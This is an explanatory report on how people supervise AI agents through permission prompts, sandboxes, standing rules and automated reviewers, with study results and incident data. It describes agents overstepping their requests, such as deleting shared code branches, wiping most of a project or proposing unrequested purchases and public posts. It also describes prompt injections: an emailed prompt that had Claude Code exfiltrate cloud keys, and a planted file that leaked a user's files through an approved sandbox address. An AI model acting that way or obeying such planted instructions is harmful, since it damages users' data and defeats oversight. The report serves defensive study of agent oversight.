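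Users can also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly all of the people who wrote rules had let Claude Code run almost anything without asking, and in the second, about half had.

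The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These choices affect the approval rate, because it counts only the prompts that people still see. Those prompts go to users who have kept them on, for commands that no rule covers. We might expect these users to refuse more often than average, which makes an approval rate of 97 percent look worse. But we can't judge their decisions without knowing how many requests they should have refused.

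### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and two users answer all of them.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 18 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 97.7% | 90% |
| Careless user | 3 of 20 | 27 of 980 | 97.0% | 15% |

The careful user approves slightly more requests than the careless one but lets through two harmful actions, compared with the careless user's 17. Someone choosing a person to supervise an agent by approval rate alone would probably pick the careless user.

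In general,

approval rate = 1 − πc − (1 − π)f

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Anthropic's figure gives the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right. It does set a limit on the catch rate. If users refuse 3 percent of all requests, the harmful requests they refuse cannot exceed 3 percent of the total, so c can be at most 0.03/π. If one request in ten were harmful, users could be catching no more than 30 percent of the harmful ones. But if 3 percent or fewer are harmful, an approval rate of 97 percent is compatible with catching all of them or none.

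Harmful requests are probably that rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify the actions of agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is not an estimate of π, because a user may want an irreversible action and a harmful one can sometimes be undone, but it suggests that a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything.

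### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic measured the catch rate by planting a harmful request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers thought it was a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know it was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

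Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked far more of the same commands.

About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the decline that Vance and colleagues found among students installing apps. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command or how many testers were in the late group. If fast workers got through more prompts, the late group may have contained more people who clicked carelessly from the start.

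Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command when it came early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Vance and colleagues' students did far better at the start, but they knew which permissions to refuse, while Anthropic's testers hadn't been told to look out for anything. Some testers may also have already been in the habit of clicking through dialogs. Either way, a break or a fresh start would not have made most of them good reviewers.

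Several features of the experiment probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The files weren't theirs, and a command that wipes a disposable test environment harms nobody. In the earlier calculation, the loss L from approving a bad request was therefore close to zero, so reading the prompts was hardly worth the effort. A programmer working on her employer's customer database has much more to lose. The participants were also being paid to get through a coding task.

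Other features made the task easier than real supervision. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The planted command was also blatant, whereas the dangerous actions in Anthropic's incident log often looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it deleted copies on a shared server. A reviewer who misses a blatant command would probably miss a deletion like this too.

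These influences have opposite effects, and nobody has measured their size. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the experiment. In the nearest comparison, an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that people can fail badly at this task, but not a reliable estimate of how often working programmers fail.

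### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners who use agents in their own work, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request, such as the file name or the title.

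A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Yet another found careful review exhausting. All three would appear in a log as frequent approvers, but the first had learned to expect harmless requests, the second was impatient and the third was tired.

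More than three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, they give dangerous requests more attention than they give the average request. Selective reading is a sensible way to use limited time, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance, so it would fail when a harmless-looking command runs a malicious script.

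Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Nearly two thirds often did so for at least one type. Developers seem to be more careful with secrets, but 21 percent often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any type. The highest was 36 percent, for using the internet or connected tools.

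Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reading the code afterwards can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that copies a password to another computer may leave no trace in the code. Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

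Developers who knew of the risks did not review agents' actions more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually. These results make it doubtful that warning people about the dangers would improve their reviewing much.

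Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, also reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers. Salerno and colleagues, though, found that practitioners take more care when more is at stake. Both findings can be true, because Salerno and colleagues asked people how they treat different requests, whereas Wu and colleagues compared different people. A developer of medical software may review her riskiest requests most closely and still review requests less closely than other developers do. She may also have other safeguards or be more willing to admit lapses.

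All these figures are self-reported. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1 percent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The older adults in the NameDrop study overestimated their reading of privacy policies many times over, and developers may similarly overestimate how carefully they handle prompts. Reports of careless reading are therefore more convincing than reports of careful reading. Both surveys also relied on volunteers, whose habits may differ from those of other users.

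### When things go wrong

Reports of real damage show how approval fails outside surveys and test environments. Zhong and colleagues drew their 290 reports of agents misusing files from sources published between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly public pages where users report software problems. They identified the user's review of the agent's actions as a factor in 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision.

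Missing prompts were therefore a more common factor than uninformative ones. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. In such a case, the user carelessly turns off a safeguard, perhaps because the prompts were annoying, and never gets to decide on the action that does the damage.

The reports don't establish that switching off prompts causes disasters. The 80 cases make up 28 percent of the collection, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so roughly this share of reports would involve automatic approval even if it made no difference to the risk. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 agent systems and may not mention the user's settings, and users who switch off prompts may also give their agents longer tasks. Judging the risk would also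 require a count of uneventful sessions.

The reports cannot show how often users catch dangerous commands either, because few people publicly report a command they refused. They do show that many failures begin with something other than the user's decision. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's behaviour contributed to 168 cases and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218, with many cases counted under more than one heading. Even an alert user would have been only one of several safeguards that needed to work.

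Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how harmful each agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. So serious mistakes do get past people who approve actions on their own projects, where they have something to lose. But the flagged sessions were not a typical sample, and an earlier standing rule may have let some of these actions through without a prompt.

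### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People who supervise an agent on the web face an extra difficulty because the website may be designed to mislead both them and the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an account registration that looks compulsory but isn't. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks by themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording, and the study counted letting it run as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement.

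Supervising the agent seemed to help people avoid manipulation. Tang and colleagues write that results improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows people avoiding the manipulation more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The largest gain was on the ticked box, which 80 percent of people watching the agent avoided, compared with a third of those working alone.

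Much of that success may be due to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Human supervisors later did worst on those same five tasks, where they avoided the manipulation 54 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in the other 11 (both figures are averages of the rates for each task). They still did better than people working alone, who avoided it 33 percent of the time on the same five tasks. The rate for each task is based on about a dozen people or fewer, so the differences between individual tasks may be mostly chance.

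These results suggest that the cases that are hard for an agent may be hard for the user too. This is a weakness of reducing prompts by having the agent handle the easy cases and ask about the hard ones. If a site asks a misleading question about sharing data, the agent is right to stop and ask, but the user then has to answer the same misleading question.

People also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised an agent. They said they had noticed none after 66 percent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 percent of those they did themselves. Several had looked only at whatever the agent was working on. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution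 is useful, but it offers little protection when an agent makes the wrong choice without doing anything that looks odd.

Thirteen of the 22 participants described having to infer why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen. These problems don't depend on repetition, since everyone supervised only eight tasks in a session of about an hour. A supervisor can therefore lose track of what matters well before approval fatigue sets in.

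### Fatigue or better supervision?

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically, but they also stop the agent more often. Anthropic found this in February 2026 by following people who had signed up since September 2025. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, which rose to more than 40 percent after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same period, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.

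Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user checks each action in advance and can refuse it then, so she rarely needs to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this interpretation and describes oversight as something that "shifts in form" with experience. If it's right, users who give up on prompts might be showing skill, as a manager does when she stops checking every email a junior colleague sends.

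The pattern could be partly mechanical. People who approve automatically have no prompts to refuse, so interrupting is their only way to stop the agent. Suppose that people who approve by hand always interrupt at one fixed rate and people who approve automatically always interrupt at a higher one. If sessions have equal numbers of turns, a move from 20 to 40 percent automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5 to 9 percent if the two rates were 1 percent and 21 percent:

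0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

In that case, no individual would have become more vigilant with experience, except by changing modes. But people who approve automatically would still be stepping in about once every five turns, which suggests that they are still watching. The figures are therefore evidence against the simplest account of fatigue, in which users switch off the prompts and stop paying attention.

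Interruptions are weaker evidence that users are watching for danger. The Decoder reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting. The largest group, 32 percent, wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. None of the listed reasons is specifically about stopping a harmful action. Wu and colleagues found similar priorities. Of the developers they surveyed, 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked for, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

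Risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, which may account for part of that difference. But Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it in other ways, and found none. These developers more often approved actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

Independent logs of coding sessions are consistent with the idea that users supervise the quality of the result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and responded with a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure in another 45.7 percent. Most of their supervision therefore came after the agent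 had finished a piece of work. The programmers were early adopters working on public projects, and people who are careless or have something to hide may be less likely to publish their logs.

Users who review an agent's finished work can also miss problems. In 41 percent of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote almost all of the code that the user kept. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves. Users kept more of the agent's output in these sessions than in those where they shared the writing, perhaps because the agent did better work or because they checked it less. The security weaknesses make less checking a plausible explanation.

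Skill may also explain why some people check on agents less often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the more a person knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did in response to each instruction. Knowledgeable people can give clearer instructions and recognise a bad result more quickly, so they have less need to check in. But someone may have long experience with an agent without knowing much about the subject. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 31.8 percent said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times. That is reasonable if the next task resembles the previous ones, but not if it involves a tool or database the agent has never used.

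Both interpretations are probably right about different parts of the job. Experienced users seem to supervise the direction of the work more actively and give less attention to individual actions. When an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, this probably works better than approving each edit, because the user can see where the work is heading and the edits are usually easy to reverse. If manual approval catches only about one dangerous command in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, a user who stops approving actions manually may not lose much protection.

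Interrupting an agent doesn't help when an action does its damage at once. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a single deletion or upload within a turn may take a fraction of a second. An experienced user who is watching closely may see it and press stop, but by then the file is gone or the password has reached someone else's computer.

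## Limits and rules set in advance

A user who can't stop an agent in time can still set limits beforehand. She can run the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files it can reach, or write standing rules about what it may do. Either way, she makes one large decision instead of many small ones, and the quality of her consent depends on how well she understands that decision.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox lets an agent act freely because the agent cannot reach anything outside it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the version in Claude Code, whose limits are enforced by the operating system. Commands can read most of the computer but can change files only in the agent's working folder. They connect to the internet through a separate program that allows only approved sites. Within these limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking. If a command tries to contact a new site, the user can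 refuse, allow it once or approve the site permanently.

A sandbox's limits also apply to every program that a command starts. This helps with commands like "python3 setup.py", which don't show what the script will do. Whatever the script contains, it can't delete files outside the sandbox or send the user's login keys to an unapproved site. Unlike a permission prompt, the sandbox protects the user even if she doesn't understand the command.

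Limits on an agent's file access and limits on its internet access depend on each other. An agent with open internet access could send out any private file it can read. If it could change any file, it could tamper with the system to get internet access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. With that reduction, a session with 200 prompts would have 32, and reading them at 12 seconds each would take about six and a half minutes instead of 40. Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison, and it has an interest in the result. But a large reduction is plausible because most of what a coding agent does is confined to one project.

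Anthropic also describes a case in which a sandbox would have worked better than any reviewer. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing about it looked unauthorised. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could connect would have prevented this.

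Sandboxing makes an agent less flexible. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and many other tools need access to particular sites. Users can let Claude ask to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, which brings back some of the prompts, or they can forbid this, in which case some commands will never run. By default, if the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a user who overlooks the warning may wrongly think she is protected.

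The sandbox covers typed commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's own file tools or the outside tools that users connect. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with internet access can still leak data the agent can read. The agent can also destroy files inside the sandbox, so the Cursor user who lost 90 percent of a project could still have lost it with a sandbox around that project.

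Approving a website can also allow more than the user has in mind. Claude Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outsider showed that this could be exploited with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox, working as designed, allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now treats approval of a site as permission to use everything the site can do, so someone who approves a code-sharing site, perhaps thinking only of downloads, also approves uploads.

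Cowork is for people who don't program, and Anthropic decided that they could not be expected to judge commands. It put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user selects. The user can let the agent only read a folder, change its contents without deleting anything, or both change and delete its contents. In the first version, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so a user who clicked "approve" out of fatigue could not let the agent out. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic later moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside it.

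Most people are much better able to choose a folder than to judge a command, because they know what they keep in the folder. Folder limits don't help much with an agent that books travel, because it has to send mail and spend money, and its mistakes affect the world outside the computer. Limiting such an agent requires rules about which actions it can take.

### Rules that put off the decision

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested such rules on 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. In August 2026, they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven were overreach:

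- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Yan compared three designs. Under per-action approval, participants decided on all 18 actions. Under automated review, a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Under standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Everyone saw the same plain description of an action when asked about it.

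| | Per-action approval | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the order and type of action, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40 percent compared with per-action approval, but they did not clearly save time because participants had to write them first. Yan expects time savings to accumulate over longer use.

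The rules did so little because most of them postponed the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced (seven for each of 35 people), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 66.8 percent. The per-action group approved 40.3 percent of the same kinds of action, and the group with the automated reviewer approved 46.1 percent.

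It's not clear why people with rules approved so much more. Fatigue probably isn't the reason, since they saw fewer prompts than the per-action group. Strict people might have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. This may explain part of the gap in approval rates, but not the lower blocking rate, which also counts automatic refusals. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan's data aren't enough to test this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

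Overreach is not necessarily harmful, because Yan counted any action that the day's tasks did not require. Some people may have been glad of the travel insurance, and even in the per-action group, 88 percent approved the call to the airport. But the gap grows without that call. The per-action group approved 32 percent of the remaining overreach, while people with rules approved 61 percent of the remaining overreach they saw.

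The private-information category shows the drawback of "ask". Both of its actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Had those 23 chosen "never", the group would have blocked 129 of its 245 overreach actions, or 53 percent, about as many as the group with the automated reviewer. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because participants didn't know what the assistant would propose. Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" but postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce before they choose it.

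The experiment was small and artificial. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it and risked none of their own money or data. Partway through, Yan also stopped assigning people at random and put all later recruits in the rules group because it was too small, so only 16 of its 35 members were randomly assigned. In the randomised sample alone, the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25 points, so the later recruits do not explain the result. The four categories were broad, and people might commit more readily to narrower rules. Yan registered the main comparisons in advance, but not the analysis of who approved what.

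Real products would also have to work out which rule applies to which action. Yan matched them by hand for the experiment but separately tested a language model that sorted 120 tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others.

### Approvals with stated bounds

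A user might find it easier to make a rule when she has a real request in front of her. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its outside tools and turns each lasting approval into a narrow standing rule. It describes every request by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new request only if the new one is no wider in any of these respects:

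(s, d, t, e) ≤ (S, D, T, E) only if s ≤ S, d ≤ D, t ≤ T and e ≤ E

The lowercase letters stand for the new request's source, destination, sensitivity and effects, the capitals stand for those the user approved, and ≤ means "no wider than". One file is narrower than the folder that contains it, and reading is narrower than reading and writing. If the user lets the agent read ordinary files in her sales folder, it can open another one without asking. Searching the rest of her computer would widen the source, and deleting a sales file would widen the effects, so the agent must ask again before doing either.

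This would have interrupted the agent that emailed a brochure and went on to leak a private file. When the agent asked to look up prices, the user could have allowed it to search only the sales folder, so its later search of her whole home folder would have triggered a new prompt. She could also have written a rule at the start, such as never sending non-project files to outsiders. ConLeash marks sensitive data and keeps the mark when the agent compresses or copies the data, so it would have blocked the final email even if she had carelessly approved every earlier step.

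Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with sixteen people on nine tasks. In six of those tasks, they compared it with an ordinary prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for a whole tool. ConLeash permitted 41.9 percent of requests without a new prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

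In the other three tasks, participants first wrote a rule in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to others or emailing only addresses at one company, and then worked freely with a real agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules. It failed on vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos". People would understand that rule, but a program can't check it without knowing what counts as touching. Michael and Roesner found the same tension between ease and precision across the 21 permission systems they surveyed. Six let users write rules in plain language, and eleven translated rules into a precise formal language. None fully combined low user effort, precise rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment.

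ConLeash comes close, but it still uses a language model to describe each request before ordinary software checks it against the rules. An error in the description can therefore wrongly let a request through or cause a needless prompt. Writing the description also took 4.7 seconds per request, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the check. ConLeash's rules also can't express a time limit, such as permission for today only.

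Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. The agents went beyond what the user had approved in 291 of 1,435 requests, and ConLeash flagged 278 of these. A tool-wide "always allow" rule flagged none, as expected, because it applies whatever the tool is doing. But Li and colleagues counted every step outside the approved bounds, harmful or not, so a user would still face a prompt for about one request in five. Flagging a step also only means asking the user about it, and Yan's participants approved two thirds of the overreach that their rules sent back to them. The user study measured what people chose and preferred, not how many harmful requests they refused.

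Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves to lasting rules, while almost half of the decisions in ConLeash were lasting approvals. One explanation is that a concrete request shows people what they are agreeing to, and the bounds on an approval limit what they risk. But the ConLeash participants all used AI agents already, and some came from university mailing lists. They were also choosing how far to extend an approval rather than setting rules for a day they hadn't seen. An experiment that offered the same people both kinds of rule would test whether the difference comes from the rules or from the participants.

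### From cookie banners to a single signal

Privacy regulators have also tried to replace repeated requests with one standing choice. The earliest major attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, had websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read and act on. Kochar and colleagues attribute its failure, and that of Do Not Track, to a lack of enforcement.

The Global Privacy Control works much like Do Not Track but has legal force in some American states. A user turns it on once, and her browser tells every site she visits not to sell or share her personal information. California requires companies to obey it and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken action against companies over it. Kochar and colleagues say compliance is improving slowly.

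The signal suits this purpose because it communicates a simple refusal. Someone who doesn't want her data sold rarely needs to give shops different answers, so she loses little by answering them all at once. The signal doesn't resolve Solove's objection that weighing the benefits of sharing data depends on the circumstances, but she can send it without doing that weighing.

The browser signal has fared worse in the EU. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have required websites to honour it. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes this requirement as the only part of the Digital Omnibus meant to make life easier for users rather than mainly for companies. The Council left it out of the negotiating position it settled on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Council's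 text would instead remove the consent requirement for six purposes, including measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being viewed. Sites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law, and negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament adopts its own position.

A four-month wait before sites can ask again would help, but much less than a binding signal that lets a person answer once for all sites. Even with the wait, someone who refuses cookies on 100 sites she visits regularly could get 300 repeat requests a year.

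Google wants the signal dropped, arguing in a submission quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) that it rests on a "proven-failed architecture". Earlier signals failed when companies were free to ignore them, so the history only partly supports Google's argument. Heer raises a better objection: the Commission's original text seemed to let publishers disregard the signal and keep asking for consent, so people who read a lot of news would still have seen many banners.

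A coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics has campaigned to restore the signal, according to noyb's *Open Letter*. They want it to be binding for each company and each purpose, Rijo (2026) writes in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*. A user could then share data with her newspaper but refuse it to an advertising network. But allowing more distinctions would also require more decisions during setup, and many people would probably leave the signal at the browser's default.

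### Preference signals for agents

Kochar and colleagues propose using such signals in agent systems. A browser can attach a preference to every request it sends, but an agent may pass the user's data along a chain of other agents, so the preference has to travel with the data. The researchers sort the preferences people might want to express into five groups: whether an agent is present, what it collects, what happens to the data afterwards, whether the agent stays once the task is over, and which decisions it makes alone.

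Today's products cover these unevenly. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. Six of the 30 let users stop company staff and contractors from reviewing their data. The documentation gave the default for only 40 percent of the settings, so people often couldn't tell what would happen if they left a setting unchanged.

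Kochar and colleagues also built eight prototypes to test whether preferences could be passed between agents. In one, a user asks for help planning a trip to Japan, and the agent she talks to attaches her preferences to every message it sends to other agents and tools. The system saves the trip to her profile unless she has set a preference, in which case it keeps nothing after the conversation ends and still gives her the same itinerary. In another prototype, an agent researches a phone on eight technology sites. Sites that honour the preference stop logging the visits, but the AI provider's own log hardly changes.

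These prototypes show that the signals are technically possible, but they don't show that companies would obey them. The common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other have no standard place for a privacy preference, and no law requires a company further down the chain to respect one. A user can check what her agent has kept if it runs on her own computer, but she has to trust the company if it runs on a company's servers. Users of Do Not Track were in the same position before regulators took up its successor. Kochar and colleagues also warn that too many controls could repeat the experience of cookie banners, and they have not yet tested their own controls on users.

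### One rule or many clicks?

A standing rule can be better consent than many clicks if the same answer is right for nearly everything it covers. Refusing the sale of personal data meets this condition, and so did refusing access to private information in Yan's experiment. A rule on spending did not, because it covered both the airport ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass she hadn't. Spending needs a narrower rule, such as a price limit or a list of approved sellers.

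Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the user catches 60 percent of the harmful ones when she answers every prompt, roughly the rate at which Yan's per-action group blocked overreach. She lets eight through. A narrow rule might permit 900 of the requests, including two of the harmful ones, and leave her to answer the other 100. If her catch rate stays the same, the number of harmful actions that go ahead is

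2 + 18 × (1 − 0.6) = 9.2

With the rule, she sees 900 fewer prompts, but about one more harmful action gets through. If seeing fewer prompts raises her catch rate to 67 percent, the same number of harmful actions get through as without the rule, and above 67 percent, fewer do. The low-prevalence effect gives some reason to expect her catch rate to improve, since 18 percent of the remaining requests are harmful instead of 2 percent. But Yan's participants became less strict when their rules sent requests back to them, so it may not.

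If she clicks "always allow" for a whole tool, and this permits 15 of the 20 harmful requests, at least 15 harmful actions will go ahead however carefully she reads the remaining prompts. For a user who pays attention, this is much worse than answering every prompt. The difference is small for someone who catches only 13.6 percent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, because about 17 of the 20 would go ahead even if she answered every prompt.

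People also discover a "never" rule that is too strict more easily than an "allow" rule that is too loose. The agent gets stuck on the strict rule, and the user finds out. A loose rule causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong, and even then a leaked file may go unnoticed. People can therefore write "never" rules with less foresight, but to give lasting permission they need to see its limits.

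Before the ConLeash study began, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. A person who does this is still approving by reflex, without weighing whether to trust the agent, but her approval now covers requests she will never see. Many Claude Code users may have written broad rules for shell commands for the same reason, though some of them work on machines where nothing valuable is at risk.

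Even a well-considered rule can go out of date. In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a user signs up for a productivity assistant and lets it open her files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks her behaviour in the background. Unless the system checks new tools against what she originally accepted, both could run under her old consent. The prototype leaves them switched off until she approves them.

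## Letting another model decide

A standing rule covers only the actions its author had in mind, but an automated reviewer judges each action as it comes up, so it can handle requests nobody foresaw. The best-documented example is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces most permission prompts with a second model's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as an opt-in research preview. Since August 2026 it has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and users have to opt out to get the prompts back.

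### How auto mode works

Many of an agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to inspect afterwards. It also generally follows the user's standing rules, but auto mode suspends any that would let almost every command through, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from the reviewer. Permission to run every Python program is one such rule.

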